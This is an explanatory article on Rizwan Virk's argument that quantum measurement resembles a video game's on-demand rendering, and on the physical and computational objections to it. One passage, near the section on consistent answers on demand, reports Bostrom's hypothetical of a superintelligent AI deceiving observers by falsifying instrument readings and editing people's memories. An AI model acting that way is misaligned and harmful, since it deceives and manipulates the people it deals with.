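# Rizwan Virk's quantum rendering argument for the simulation hypothesis, and the objections to it

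## What Virk argues, and the physics and game design behind it

The rendering argument is an argument for the simulation hypothesis, the claim that a computation run in another reality produces the world we experience. Rizwan Virk, a video game designer and computer scientist, makes it in his book *The Simulation Hypothesis* (2019, revised 2025). On a common reading of quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms and light, a particle has no definite position until something measures it. Virk thinks this closely resembles how a video game saves computing power by drawing only the part of its world that the player can see at that moment. He takes the resemblance as evidence that our world is also computed.

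Virk has degrees in computer science from MIT and in management from Stanford. His games, including *Tap Fish*, have had millions of players. *Pop Apocalypse*, a podcast from Harvard's Center for the Study of World Religions, introduced him in 2025 as the founder of Play Labs, a programme for game start-ups at MIT, and as a teacher at Arizona State University. He told ManyBooks, in *Do We Live in a Video Game?*, that he had been fascinated by the idea of a simulated world since first watching *The Matrix*, the 1999 film whose characters live in one without knowing it. In 2016, a game of virtual reality table tennis made him wonder how long it would take to build such a world. Virk recalls in *The Simulated Multiverse*, a later book, that he had just sold his last game company and was trying out a start-up's headset. When the match ended, he tried to put his paddle down on the virtual table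 and nearly fell over when he leaned on it.

An article followed in 2017, and Virk told ManyBooks that it was popular enough for him to turn it into a book. Bayview Books published the first edition of *The Simulation Hypothesis* in April 2019. Kirkus Reviews found it "unexpectedly persuasive" but doubted that most readers would come away convinced. The second edition appeared in July 2025 with over a hundred pages of new and edited material, according to Virk's own site, Zen Entrepreneur. In September 2025, Virk told the physicist Brian Keating that the new edition was needed because ChatGPT did not exist when he wrote the first, and AI had since moved faster than he predicted (*MIT Simulation Scientist Says The Matrix Is REAL!*, Into the Impossible podcast). Quantum physics is only one part of his case, which also draws on AI, virtual reality and the mystical traditions of several religions.

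### The quantum physics

Most of the physics that Virk relies on appears in the double-slit experiment. A lamp shines on a wall with two narrow slits, and a screen behind the wall records where the light lands. The screen shows alternating bright and dark bands because waves from the two slits reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others. Experimenters can turn the source down until it emits one photon at a time, a photon being the smallest unit of light. Each photon then makes a single dot, as a particle would. But after thousands of dots, the same bands appear, however long the gap between photons, so the bands cannot come from photons interacting with each other. Electrons and molecules behave the same way.

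Quantum mechanics accounts for the bands with amplitudes. An amplitude is a complex number attached to a possible outcome, and one can picture it as an arrow with a length and a direction. To find the probability that a photon lands on a given spot, one adds the arrow for the route through the left slit (a) to the arrow for the route through the right slit (b), and squares the length of the result:

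P = |a + b|² = |a|² + |b|² + interference term

The last term is positive where the arrows point the same way and negative where they oppose each other. Suppose each arrow has length 0.1, so that either slit alone gives a probability of 0.01. Where the arrows line up, the two slits together give 0.2², or 0.04, twice the sum of the separate probabilities. Where the arrows point in opposite directions, they add to zero, and no photon lands there, although photons did when only one slit was open.

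A superposition is a state that combines several possible outcomes in this way, each with its own amplitude. This differs from simply not knowing which slit a photon went through. If every photon went through one slit and the other slit had no effect on it, the probability would be 0.02 at both spots and there would be no dark bands.

A measurement here is an interaction that leaves a record of some property in another system. If experimenters place detectors at the slits, each photon registers at only one slit, and the bands disappear. Entanglement explains why the bands disappear. Two systems are entangled when separate descriptions of each cannot add up to a full description of the pair. For example, laboratories can produce two photons that each have an even chance of passing a polarising filter, but that both pass or both stop whenever the two filters are at the same angle. Experimenters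 at the two filters cannot use this to send each other messages, because neither controls the result.

A detector at the slits becomes entangled with the photon. Their joint state combines "left slit, detector reads left" with "right slit, detector reads right". This entanglement multiplies the interference term by a factor that depends on how much the detector's two states differ. The factor is 1 if the states are identical, so the bands stay, and 0 if they are perfectly distinguishable, which leaves only |a|² + |b|². Any physical trace that distinguishes the path a particle took is called which-way information, and the formula has no term for whether anybody reads it.

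Air molecules and stray light leave such traces all the time. Decoherence is the loss of visible interference when a system becomes correlated with its surroundings. It happens almost at once for anything as large as a grain of dust, which is why nobody sees everyday objects in two places. But decoherence does not select an outcome. The joint state of the grain and the air still contains both alternatives, even though an experimenter who looks finds only one.

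Physicists disagree about how to close that gap. In collapse interpretations, the superposition really changes into one of its possible outcomes, with a probability given by that outcome's squared amplitude. In the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, every outcome occurs without any collapse, each in its own branch of the world, and an observer sees only the result in their own branch. A third view is that consciousness causes collapse, so a superposition lasts until a mind becomes aware of the result. Few physicists have ever held this view, and Eugene Wigner, its best-known defender, later gave it up.

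### How a game saves work

An online game runs on at least two computers. A central one, the server, stores data on the state of the world, such as where each tree stands, who owns which sword, and how much health a monster has left. It sends each player's computer the data for the area around that player's character, and many times a second that computer works out what the scene looks like from where the character stands. This last step, turning stored data into the picture a player sees, is called rendering. Rendering takes a lot of computation, so programs skip whatever is outside the field of view or behind a wall.

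Virk's favourite example is the 1993 shooting game *Doom*. He told Sean Illing of Vox that it was the first big game to draw only what was visible from its virtual camera, according to interview excerpts reposted by a forum user in *Why this computer scientist thinks reality might be a video game* (C C, 2019). He said programmers in the 1980s would have called a three-dimensional world like *World of Warcraft* impossible because no machine could compute so many pixels. Faster chips and drawing fewer things both helped make such worlds possible.

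Rendering only what the player can see reduces the graphics work, but not the data the game stores. A tree behind the player still has a definite position on the server. The novelist Peter Watts, who makes the same comparison with quantum mechanics in *Virtual Appearances, Virtual Realities*, notes that a virtual reality headset keeps the variables for the scene behind the wearer's head but does not render it.

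A second programming technique, lazy evaluation, goes further by computing a value only when another step needs it. Virk illustrated this for Keating with a line of code that sets x equal to 2 to the fourth power. A lazy program stores the instruction and calculates the answer, 16, only if a later line uses x. Unlike in the case of the tree, the machine holds no finished value beforehand.

Virk uses *FarmVille*, a game in which players grow crops, to apply the same idea to the past. The computer need not track a field second by second while its owner is away. When the owner logs in, the program uses the probability that, say, locusts came in the last twenty-four hours to determine whether they did, then fills in a matching history. Games with many players must also stay consistent, so if one player cuts down a tree, everyone else must find it cut down. Virk told Keating that synchronising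 players in this way reminded him of entanglement, and of the puzzle of how several observers' measurements come to agree.

### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the rendering argument runs as follows.

1. A computer that runs a simulated world has limited resources.
2. Designers of simulated worlds save those resources by rendering on demand, computing what a player perceives only when it is needed.
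3. In our world, quantum properties become definite only on observation.
4. A simulation that renders on demand would explain this better than a physical world does.
5. Therefore quantum measurement is evidence that we live in a simulation.

Virk gave the first two premises to Illing almost in these terms. He said the history of game development "is all about optimizing limited resources", and that the core of every optimization technique is to "only render that which is being observed". For the third, he told ManyBooks that the most interesting lesson of his research was that only what someone observes takes form in physical reality, while everything else remains a probability. He stated the fourth most plainly in a 2021 interview, BBC Science Focus' *The Matrix*, where he said that the observer effect "doesn't make sense if you live in a single physical reality" but does fit a world rendered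 when needed.

Virk calls this class of evidence "conditional rendering". In the chapter on evidence, which opens Perlego's e-book sample of *The Simulation Hypothesis*, he includes experiments in which physicists vary the double-slit set-up to see whether nature works like a game. He adds that they are "by no means conclusive" and that the chapter moves into speculation. The publisher, Penguin Random House, is less careful in its description of the second edition, which says that simulation theory explains quantum indeterminacy.

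The conclusion does not follow from the premises by logic alone. Virk compares two hypotheses and prefers the one that makes a strange fact less strange, so the argument depends almost entirely on premise 4. Premises 1 and 2 also raise a problem, because they describe human engineers and the argument has to extend them to whoever built our world. Virk told Keating that the rules outside a simulation need not resemble the rules inside it, and that it is very hard for anyone inside to know what is outside. If so, it is also hard to know whether the outer computer is short of computing power.

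The argument needs premise 3 to mean that before a measurement there is no fact about which state a particle is in. When Virk described quantum indeterminacy to Illing, he made the weaker claim that a particle is in one of several states and we don't know which until we look. That is also true of a coin hidden under a cup, and we can explain the coin without a simulation. The dark bands on the screen support the stronger claim, but it still depends on an interpretation of quantum theory.

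Virk does not commit to one interpretation. In the conversation with Keating, he adopted collapse "for a moment" but said that many-worlds also makes more sense in a simulated world. He told ManyBooks that copying a physical universe would take a lot of resources, whereas copying a game's data is quick. This is in tension with premise 2, since a program that runs every branch needs far more computation than one that draws a single scene. Virk gave Keating a partial answer when he suggested that a simulation might prune the branches that lead nowhere useful, but pruning would be an extra assumption that the double-slit experiment does not require.

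### How firmly Virk holds it

In the same conversation Virk said that he is not a physicist and relies on physicists' interpretations of quantum mechanics. He also left open what triggers the rendering, saying it might be an observer, a measurement or an interaction, and that the golden rule is to render only what is needed. He had made a stronger claim before the book, in an essay for the website HackerNoon titled *Riz Virk Explains Why Quantum Physics, AI, & Eastern Mystics All Agree*. There he called consciousness the best answer physicists had found to what causes collapse, and likened it to a player logging in. The later wording is much closer to the physics but weakens the comparison with games, because a game program draws a scene for a player, and an air molecule bouncing off a dust grain does not obviously involve one.

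Keating raised a related problem. A system that renders only what someone observes must detect when someone is observing, and in quantum mechanics that detection is itself a measurement, which would destroy the superposition the system was supposed to leave intact. Virk answered by separating two versions of the hypothesis. In the role-playing version, we are players who exist outside the simulation and watch through our characters, as in *The Matrix*. In the other, we are non-player characters, programs with no outside player, and what the system renders depends on where we are in the simulation. Virk thus suggested who the observer might be but didn't explain how the system detects one. A defender could reply that a program reading its own memory makes no physical measurement inside the world it computes, so Keating's problem need not arise.

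Virk allows the claim to be read anywhere between metaphor and literal truth. At one end, the video game is a metaphor for a very complex reality, the latest in a line of religious metaphors such as the wheel of rebirth. At the other, the world literally runs on an advanced computer. He also divides the hypothesis into four propositions that readers can accept or reject separately: that the world consists of information, that something computes the information, that the result is rendered for us, and that the whole thing is a purposeful hoax. Only the third draws directly on the comparison with games. Virk himself leans towards the literal end. In 2019 he told Digital Trends, in *Are we living in a simulation?*, that he put the chance of a simulation somewhere between 50 and 100 per cent. He based that figure on his whole case, including Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, and not on quantum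 mechanics alone.

### Earlier versions

The physicist Thomas Campbell connected quantum measurement with computing on demand before Virk did. In his trilogy *My Big TOE* (2003), he argued that physical reality is virtual, computed for conscious players who receive it as data. He has since proposed experiments to test the idea.

In *The Virtual Reality Conjecture*, Brian Whitworth (2011) proposed a mechanism in which the physical world is the output of quantum processing on a nonphysical grid of nodes. In this model, a photon is a program whose copies spread from node to node like a ripple. When the copies reach a screen, the nodes there are already processing the screen's matter, so they overload and restart. The photon lands at the first node to restart the whole photon program, and the remaining copies vanish, which is what physicists call collapse. Whitworth also offers a reason why the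 photon's chance of landing at a node depends on the squared amplitude of its wave. The node's share of the processing grows with the square of the wave's height there, and so does its chance of restarting the program first.

Whitworth's model differs from Virk's in two ways. It does not need a player, because in Whitworth's account everything in the world observes everything else, so a detector in an empty room is as good an observer as a person. It also saves no computation while a photon travels. Copies of the photon program take every available path to the screen, and the system discards all but one at the end. Whitworth concedes that this might seem inefficient, but answers that a system looking for the best path would have to calculate every path anyway.

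## Whether quantum mechanics works like a program that saves computing

The rendering argument depends on premise 4, that rendering on demand would explain quantum measurement better than a physical world does. That premise requires an unmeasured particle to resemble work that a program has put off. Undrawn scenery in a game is a poor match because the server already stores its position. If unmeasured particles were like this scenery, premise 3 would be false.

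Lazy evaluation comes closer, since the machine holds no finished value before it runs the code. But Virk's line of code always gives 16, whenever the program runs it and whatever else the program calculates, so the answer is effectively fixed once the programmer has written the line. In 1964 the physicist John Bell found a way to test whether the properties of particles could be fixed in advance like this.

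### Bell's theorem

John Clauser and three colleagues published the usual version of the test in 1969. It can use the photon pairs from the earlier example, which both pass or both stop whenever the two polarising filters are at the same angle. Two experimenters, usually called Alice and Bob, each receive one photon from every pair. Alice sets her filter at 0° or 45°, and Bob sets his at 22.5° or 67.5°, each choosing at random every time. They write +1 if a photon passes and −1 if it stops, then multiply their two results, which gives +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree.

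After measuring many pairs, they calculate the average product for each of the four combinations of angles. They add three of these averages and subtract the fourth, the one for 0° with 67.5°, to get the correlation score.

Suppose every photon carries preset answers. Alice's photon has the answer a for 0° and a′ for 45°, while Bob's has b for 22.5° and b′ for 67.5°. Suppose also that neither experimenter's choice of angle affects the other's photon, and that the answers do not depend on which angles they are about to choose. Each pair then contributes

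ab + a′b + a′b′ − ab′ = b(a + a′) + b′(a′ − a)

If a and a′ are the same, the second bracket is zero and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, the first is zero and the second is 2 or −2. Every pair therefore contributes 2 or −2, so the average cannot exceed 2.

Quantum mechanics predicts a higher score. The chance that the two results agree is the squared cosine of the angle between the filters. In the three combinations that are added, the filters are 22.5° apart, so the results agree 85.4 per cent of the time and the average product is 0.707. In the fourth, which is subtracted, the filters are 67.5° apart and the average product is −0.707. The score is therefore four times 0.707, or about 2.83, the most that quantum mechanics allows. Experimenters have measured scores above 2 many times.

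Delaying the calculation does not remove the limit. Suppose two laptops stand in for the photons, starting with the same instructions and the same list of random numbers, and each calculates its answer only when someone enters an angle. If neither has access to the angle entered on the other, their score still cannot exceed 2. Bell's theorem does allow preset values that are not local. In pilot-wave theory, for example, particles always have definite positions, but a measurement in one place can instantly affect a particle somewhere else.

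Thomas Campbell, whose trilogy anticipated Virk's argument, uses this gap in his reply. In *On testing the simulation theory* (2017), Campbell, Owhadi and colleagues point out that distance inside a simulation does not restrict the server. Changing the stored values of two particles takes the same work whether they are a metre or a light year apart. This is a fair answer to Bell, since a program with access to both angles can easily produce a score of 2.83.

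A server that ignores distance could just as easily produce a score of 4. The program would make the results agree in three of the combinations and disagree in the fourth. Half of each experimenter's photons would still pass at random, so neither experimenter could use the results to send a message. Such a server therefore explains why the score can exceed 2 but not why it stops at 2.83, a limit that quantum mechanics gives without any server.

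### The cost of an unmeasured state

A game saves computing on whatever no player is looking at, but quantum particles take more computing to simulate when they are unobserved. Describing n coins as heads or tails takes n bits. A quantum description of particles with two possible states each needs an amplitude for every combination of states, so two particles need four amplitudes, three need eight, and n need up to 2ⁿ.

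Describing 50 particles takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ amplitudes. Storing them on an ordinary computer, at a typical 16 bytes each, would take 18 petabytes. Describing 300 particles takes about 2 × 10⁹⁰ amplitudes, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Once someone has measured all the particles, one bit per particle is enough to record the results, so the record for 50 particles fits into seven bytes.

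Some quantum systems can be simulated with fewer than 2ⁿ amplitudes. Particles that are not entangled need only two amplitudes each, and physicists have shortcuts for many other systems, but no known shortcut works for all of them. A designer short of computing power could have avoided the problem by choosing classical physics, where 50 two-state particles need 50 bits whether or not anyone has looked at them.

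Virk came close to this point himself when he told Keating on Into the Impossible that without superposition "we wouldn't need quantum computers" and could run a simulation with classical computing and classical physics. He was explaining why a simulator might use qubits, the two-state quantum systems that serve as memory in a quantum computer. But the remark supports the objection more than it supports his argument, because if a classical world would run on simpler machinery, a shortage of resources is a reason to expect a classical world.

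A quantum computer could simulate quantum mechanics with far less computing than a classical one, since it needs only about n qubits to represent n two-state particles. But superposition would then already exist in base reality, where rendering has not explained it. The computer would also update the whole superposition at every step, rather than leave parts of it uncomputed until someone looked. Simulators who live in a quantum world might want to copy it, but then our world would be quantum because theirs is, not to save computing.

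Campbell and colleagues offer a different defence. They argue that quantum mechanics is itself a way of saving computation. A program with limited resources has to calculate with incomplete information. Doing this well is mathematically similar to playing a game against an opponent, in which the best strategies involve random moves. They conclude that an efficient simulation "would have to play dice". They add that quantum mechanics can be read as a form of Bayesian reasoning (the standard method for updating probabilities given evidence) that uses complex numbers.

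This gives a reason for randomness, but not for amplitudes. Ordinary probabilities would take much less computing, because a program that uses them can pick one outcome at each step and forget the rest. It could not do this and still produce the dark bands in the double-slit experiment, which appear only if the contributions from both slits cancel. In *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson jokes that anyone simulating our world has "a clear preference for the 2-norm over the 1-norm". The 1-norm applies to ordinary probabilities, which add up to one, and the 2-norm to amplitudes, whose squared sizes add up to one. A designer trying to save computing would have had good reason to prefer the 1-norm.

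### Arguments that no computer could do it

Physicists face the same difficulty when they use ordinary computers to study quantum materials. One of their main tools, quantum Monte Carlo, turns a quantum problem into a classical one with an extra dimension and samples its configurations at random. Each configuration has a weight, which can be treated as a probability as long as it is not negative. In many systems some weights are negative or complex, so the sampling breaks down. Physicists call this the sign problem.

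Ringel and Kovrizhin (2017), in *Quantized gravitational responses and the sign problem*, showed that no local change of variables can remove the sign problem for certain materials. Their main example is a state of matter in which disturbances travel in only one direction along each edge. If all the weights were positive, every disturbance would need a partner travelling the opposite way on the same edge, and this state has none. A non-local change of variables would always work, but the computing needed to find it grows exponentially with the size of the system.

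The paper makes no claim about simulated universes, but news articles reported it as proof that we do not live in one. In his October 2017 blog post *Because you asked*, Aaronson gave four reasons why the paper does not prove this. First, the result concerns one method and only local changes of variables. Second, nobody had proved that ordinary computers cannot efficiently simulate quantum ones, although most computer scientists believe they cannot. Third, a simulator could use a quantum computer. Fourth, a simulator with an ordinary computer could spend a trillion years on each second of our experience without our noticing. The last two reasons protect the simulation hypothesis but are less useful to Virk, because a simulator that can spend a trillion years on each second has little need to save computing.

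Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, argue that no computer of any size could simulate the universe. They start from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent set of axioms that a program could list, and that is rich enough for arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. They apply this, along with related theorems by Alfred Tarski and Gregory Chaitin, to a future theory of quantum gravity. They conclude that no algorithm could capture every physical truth, and that a complete theory would need a "non-algorithmic" source of truth. Since a simulation is an algorithm, it would leave some truths out. Faizal's university called this a mathematical proof in a press release, UBC Okanagan News' *UBCO study debunks the idea that the universe is a computer simulation* (2025).

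Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that a program can run without proving everything that is true about it. Redden's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to simple rules. No general method can determine whether any given pattern will eventually settle down, but a computer can easily work out the next step. Incompleteness would prevent a simulation only if nature had to solve an uncomputable problem to get from one moment to the next, and Redden notes there is no evidence that it does.

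This reply seems right. Faizal and colleagues cite real results, such as the proof that no algorithm can determine in general whether a quantum material has an energy gap above its lowest state. But that proof applies to idealised materials of unlimited size, and a simulation could compute how a finite piece behaves without answering the general question. Their conclusion also assumes that the non-algorithmic source of truth exists in nature. Even if it did, an outer universe might have it too. Aaronson made this point in 2024, before their paper appeared, in *On whether we're living in a simulation*, where he asked why a larger universe with uncomputable physics could not simulate a smaller one that also had it.

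The astrophysicist Franco Vazza based his objection on energy instead. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, combines a limit on how much information can fit inside a region of space with the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. He uses them to estimate the cost of three simulations:

- **The visible universe in full detail.** Storing the data would take more energy than the universe contains.
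- **The Earth in full detail.** Starting the simulation would take as much energy as converting all the stars in a typical globular cluster, and each further step would cost about the same again.
- **The Earth in low detail.** The simulation would need to be just fine enough to match observations of high-energy neutrinos, particles that pass right through the planet. The starting energy is modest by astronomical standards, but even a black hole working as a computer would need geological ages to simulate one second.

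Virk suggested to Keating that quantum computing might answer worries about the number of particles. Vazza argues that it would not, because his limits apply to any machine that obeys our physics. But he accepts that a universe with very different physical constants could run the low-detail version, and that his limits do not rule out a simulation of a single mind.

In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom replies that the calculation is irrelevant because a simulation needs to include only enough of the world to seem real to the people inside it. On this view, it can produce a plausible reading at the detector without computing a neutrino's journey through the Earth. Vazza had anticipated a similar objection, arguing that once many people share a world and do experiments in it, the simulation quickly grows into a detailed model of the planet. In *Physicists Keep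 Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a Simulism post about their 2026 commentary on Vazza's paper, Edge and Brown object that he asserts this growth without demonstrating it. In their view, the simulation needs to be consistent only where someone is checking.

### Consistent answers on demand

Writing for Big Think, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder (2021) asks what algorithm could recognise conscious beings and their intentions, then fill in the details they are about to examine without ever producing a visible contradiction. Her example is climate models, which cannot resolve anything smaller than about 10 kilometres. Small-scale processes affect large-scale ones, so modellers have to add approximations. They can check the results against the real climate, but a programmer who has only the simulation has nothing to compare it with.

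She had raised a related problem in *no we probably dont live in computer* (2017), a post on her blog, Backreaction. She wrote that there would be little point in running the simulation if the programmer could predict what people would investigate next, and that the people would not really be living in a simulation if the programmer copied the right data from the outside world.

Quantum mechanics makes this demand harder to meet. In *FarmVille*, the program can generate last night's locusts from a single probability. But suppose Alice measures one photon of an entangled pair today, and Bob measures the other next week at an angle he has not yet chosen. Even if the program doesn't generate Bob's result until he measures, it has to keep a record of what Alice did and how the two photons are related, so that it can give him the right statistics at every possible angle. For many entangled particles,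 the only known record that works for every possible measurement is the full set of amplitudes, or something that takes as much computing to use.

Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent AI could deceive observers by inventing details as required and altering the readings of measuring devices. Because the observers' brains are part of the simulation, it could also predict where they were about to look. If someone noticed a mistake, the simulators could edit that person's memory or go back to an earlier save point. Bostrom points out that our brains do something similar in dreams, which usually convince us despite being full of anomalies.

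This may be enough to keep the simulation hypothesis viable, but it does not supply the algorithm that Hossenfelder asks for. It also weakens the rendering argument. If simulators can make any set of results look consistent, they could have done the same for a classical world with less computing. The strange behaviour of particles would then be very weak evidence about whether anyone is saving computing.

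In the comments under his 2017 post, Aaronson suggests that large quantum computers could test one version of the cheating idea. In this version, as in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, an ordinary computer imitates quantum effects roughly and only as needed. Some problems are thought to be very slow to solve on an ordinary computer but have answers that are easy to check. A rough imitation of a quantum computer would fail on these, unless the simulators also falsified the checking. Success would not rule out a simulation running on a quantum computer, as Aaronson says.

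### The Planck length as a pixel

Virk sees another sign of computing in the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, which he compares to a pixel. Physicists obtain this length by combining the gravitational constant, Planck's constant and the speed of light. Keating objected that the same three constants also give a Planck mass of about 0.00002 grams. Nobody thinks this is the smallest possible mass, and Keating said he could easily measure masses a thousand times smaller in his laboratory. So a quantity made from fundamental constants need not be a smallest unit.

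Virk answered that one can write down half a Planck length but cannot measure anything that small. He compared this to a game in which an object has moved half a pixel. The program can calculate the new position, but the screen cannot show it until the object reaches the next pixel. He left open whether space and time come in smallest units.

Many physicists expect measurement to fail near the Planck length, because probing such a short distance would take enough energy to form a black hole. But a limit on measurement does not imply a grid. An ordinary light microscope cannot show details much smaller than the wavelength of light, but that does not mean the specimen is made of blocks that size. A grid would also conflict with special relativity, according to Backreaction, and physicists who looked for the resulting effects found none.

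The pixel idea also fits badly with rendering on demand. Bostrom calls it "wildly computationally profligate" to base a simulation on a uniform grid covering the observable universe. In Virk's own comparison, the game calculates positions more finely than the screen can show them, so the pixels don't reduce the amount of calculation.

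## What experiments show about observation

The comparison with games works best if "observation" in premise 3 means that a person looks, or at least could look. Experiments can test part of this by showing whether the bands (fringes) in the double-slit experiment disappear only when somebody could learn which path a particle took, or whenever the path leaves any trace.

### Why an unread trace is enough

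Quantum mechanics gives a definite answer. Let ψ1 and ψ2 be the waves for the two paths, meaning the amplitudes at a given spot on the screen for a particle that comes by path 1 or path 2. Suppose the particle also changes something else on its way, such as a detector, an air molecule or a second photon. Call this the marker. It ends up in state m1 if the particle takes path 1 and in state m2 if it takes path 2, so the joint state is

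(ψ1 m1 + ψ2 m2) / √2

To find the chance of landing on the spot, one adds up the chances of landing there with each possible reading of the marker. If reading k has amplitude uₖ in state m1 and vₖ in state m2, the amplitude for that spot and that reading together is (ψ1uₖ + ψ2vₖ)/√2. Squaring its size gives

½|ψ1|²|uₖ|² + ½|ψ2|²|vₖ|² + Re(uₖ\*vₖ ψ1\*ψ2)

The star marks a complex conjugate, which reverses the angle of the arrow, and Re means the real part. In each marker state the chances of all the readings add up to one, so summing over the readings leaves

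P = ½|ψ1|² + ½|ψ2|² + Re(g ψ1\*ψ2)

Here g, the overlap of the two marker states, is the sum of all the terms uₖ\*vₖ. Qureshi (2025) derives the same result in *The Enigma of Delayed Choice Quantum Eraser*. As before, g is 1 when the marker states are identical and 0 when they are perfectly distinguishable, which leaves no fringes. In between, the fringes are faint. Physicists measure how clear the fringes are with the visibility, which is the difference between the highest and lowest intensities divided by their sum. The visibility equals the size of g when the two waves are equally strong.

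The full pattern on the screen is the same whether or not anyone measures the marker, and whichever property of it they measure. Once the particle and the marker have separated, nothing that happens to the marker alone can restore the fringes in the full set of screen data.

The surroundings can mark which path a particle took. In *Decoherence of matter waves by thermal emission of radiation* (2004), Hackermüller, Hornberger and colleagues heated C70 molecules, hollow cages of 70 carbon atoms, with a laser until they glowed, then sent them through three gold gratings. A photon from a molecule carries information about where the molecule was if the photon's wavelength is no longer than the distance between the paths, about a thousandth of a millimetre. With the laser off, the interference fringes had a visibility of 47 per cent. This fell to 29 per cent at a laser power of 3 watts, 7 per cent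 at 6 watts and zero at 10.5 watts, in good agreement with decoherence theory. One or two visible photons per molecule were enough to halve the visibility.

Nobody used those photons to find out the molecules' paths. The experimenters observed where the molecules landed at every laser power, so this observation cannot explain why the fringes were present at 0 watts and gone at 10.5 watts.

### The delayed-choice quantum eraser

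A more complicated experiment seems at first to give the observer a larger role. Kim, Yu and colleagues (2000), in *A Delayed Choice Quantum Eraser*, shone a laser through two slits onto a crystal. The crystal sometimes turned a laser photon into an entangled pair, either in region A behind one slit or in region B behind the other. One photon of each pair, the signal, went to a movable detector, D0, which did the job of the screen. The other, the idler, served as the path marker and could end up at any of four detectors:

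- **D3** received idlers only from region A, so a click there identified the path.
- **D4** received idlers only from region B, and also identified the path.
- **D1 and D2** stood behind a half-silvered mirror where the routes from A and B came together. An idler from either region could reach either detector, so a click at D1 or D2 gave no information about the path. This is the "erasure".

Half-silvered mirrors earlier on the route sent each idler at random to either the first two detectors or the last two. The idler arrived about 8 nanoseconds after its partner had hit D0. An electronic counter matched the two photons of each pair, so the experimenters could sort the hits at D0 by which detector the idler had reached. The D3 and D4 groups had no fringes. The D1 and D2 groups both had fringes, but the peaks of the D2 fringes fell on the troughs of the D1 fringes.

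Suppose the fringes are perfect and we count only the pairs whose idlers reach D1 or D2. If 1,000 signal photons land at a peak of the D1 pattern, all of their idlers go to D1. If another 1,000 land at the neighbouring trough, all of their idlers go to D2. If another 1,000 land halfway between, 500 of their idlers go to each detector. The total is 1,000 at all three places, so D0 shows no fringes until someone sorts the data by idler detector.

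According to Physics World's *The quantum eraser doesn't rewrite the past*, people often claim that the experiment shows present measurements altering earlier events. The total at D0 doesn't support this, since it is the same whatever happens to the idlers. *A Standard Quantum Mechanical Treatment to Rationalize the Delayed-Choice Quantum Eraser* (Badhan, Pranvi and colleagues, 2026) explains the results forwards in time, with the later detections only sorting the earlier ones. When a signal photon lands at a peak, the waves from A and B reach that spot in step. Because the pair is entangled, this leaves the idler in a combination of the two routes, and the last mirror sends an idler in that combination to D1. At a trough the waves are out of step, and the mirror sends the idler to D2. An idler that goes to D3 or D4 instead is equally likely to reach either, wherever its partner landed.

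### The tests that Campbell and colleagues proposed

Campbell and colleagues interpret the quantum eraser experiment differently, suggesting that the pattern depends on whether path data exists and is available when somebody looks at the screen data. On this view, a detector is part of the simulation, and a detection alone does not trigger rendering. Virk himself did not predict this and left open what triggers the rendering.

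Their simplest test is to leave the detectors at the slits switched on but unplug the cables to the recording device. If they are right, the fringes should return. In the eraser experiment, they propose removing the counter that matches the pairs and recording only D0, which they predict would then show fringes without any sorting.

In another test, the experimenter saves the path data from a double-slit experiment on one USB drive and the screen data on another, and repeats this to get many pairs. The experimenter then destroys a random half of the path drives beyond recovery before anyone reads the screen data. Campbell and colleagues would count the test as a success if fringes appeared only on the screen drives whose matching path drives had been destroyed.

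Quantum mechanics predicts no fringes in any of these cases. A working detector changes state before its signal reaches the cable, so g is already 0. Removing the counter from the eraser only prevents the experimenter from sorting the hits, and the unsorted total is flat. Destroying a drive does not undo the measurement recorded on it.

The difference is clearest in a further test, in which a computer uses where a signal photon lands to predict whether its partner's path will be kept or erased. Campbell and colleagues calculate that the path is almost certain to be kept if the photon lands in a dark fringe, and has a one in three chance of being kept if it lands in a bright one. Their calculation treats all the erased pairs as forming a single set of fringes, but the pairs form two sets that cancel out. The chance is therefore one half wherever the photon lands, so the computer's predictions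 would be no better than chance.

If their predictions were correct, people could send messages faster than light. Suppose Alice receives the signal photons while Bob, a light year away, holds the path data. For each batch of several thousand photons, Bob either keeps the data or makes it unavailable. Alice could read his choice at once by checking whether her batch had fringes. De Barros and Oas (2016) point out in *Can we Falsify the Consciousness-Causes-Collapse Hypothesis in Quantum Mechanics?* that if unsorted eraser data depended on what happened to the idler, it would allow messages of this kind, even into the past.

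This alone does not refute Campbell and colleagues, because a server that ignores distance could permit such messages. Only an experiment can settle whether our world permits them.

### What the experiments found

The experiment with heated molecules is already evidence against the proposal. The photons they emitted escaped into the surroundings and left no data anyone could use, yet the fringes vanished. Campbell and colleagues could reply that some record survived in the walls of the apparatus. But then the heat and debris of a destroyed USB drive would presumably count as a record too, and their own test should produce no fringes.

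A recent experiment avoids this problem by sending the markers into space. In *Complementarity Test with Unmeasured, Permanently Inaccessible Path Markers*, Gauthier, Patel and colleagues (2026) made entangled pairs of photons in a Santa Barbara laboratory. One photon of each pair, the signal, entered an interferometer, a device that splits light between two paths and recombines it. The polarisation of the other photon, the idler, was the only marker of the signal's path. A fibre carried the idler to the roof, where the experimenters could erase the marker, detect it intact or reflect the idler into the sky.

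A model of the launch optics, the atmosphere, the Milky Way and intergalactic space implies that 73 to 82 per cent of the launched idler photons will travel for ever without hitting anything or leaving a record of the path. Since they move at the speed of light, nobody on Earth can ever catch up with them.

The experimenters first checked that the markers worked. In the data set they describe in most detail, erasing the marker and sorting the pairs gave fringes with a visibility of 57 per cent, while detecting the marker intact gave 1.3 per cent. The unsorted data had a visibility of about 0.6 per cent, whether they erased the marker, detected it intact or launched it. They attribute this remaining visibility to flaws in the apparatus, such as imperfect control of polarisation.

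Over 6.6 hours and about 100 million detections, launching the idlers did not significantly change the unsorted fringes. With 95 per cent confidence, any added fringe was less than 16 per cent of what full restoration would have produced. That limit depends on a model of how many idlers escape, but the data would be consistent with full restoration only if the model overstated that number more than sixfold.

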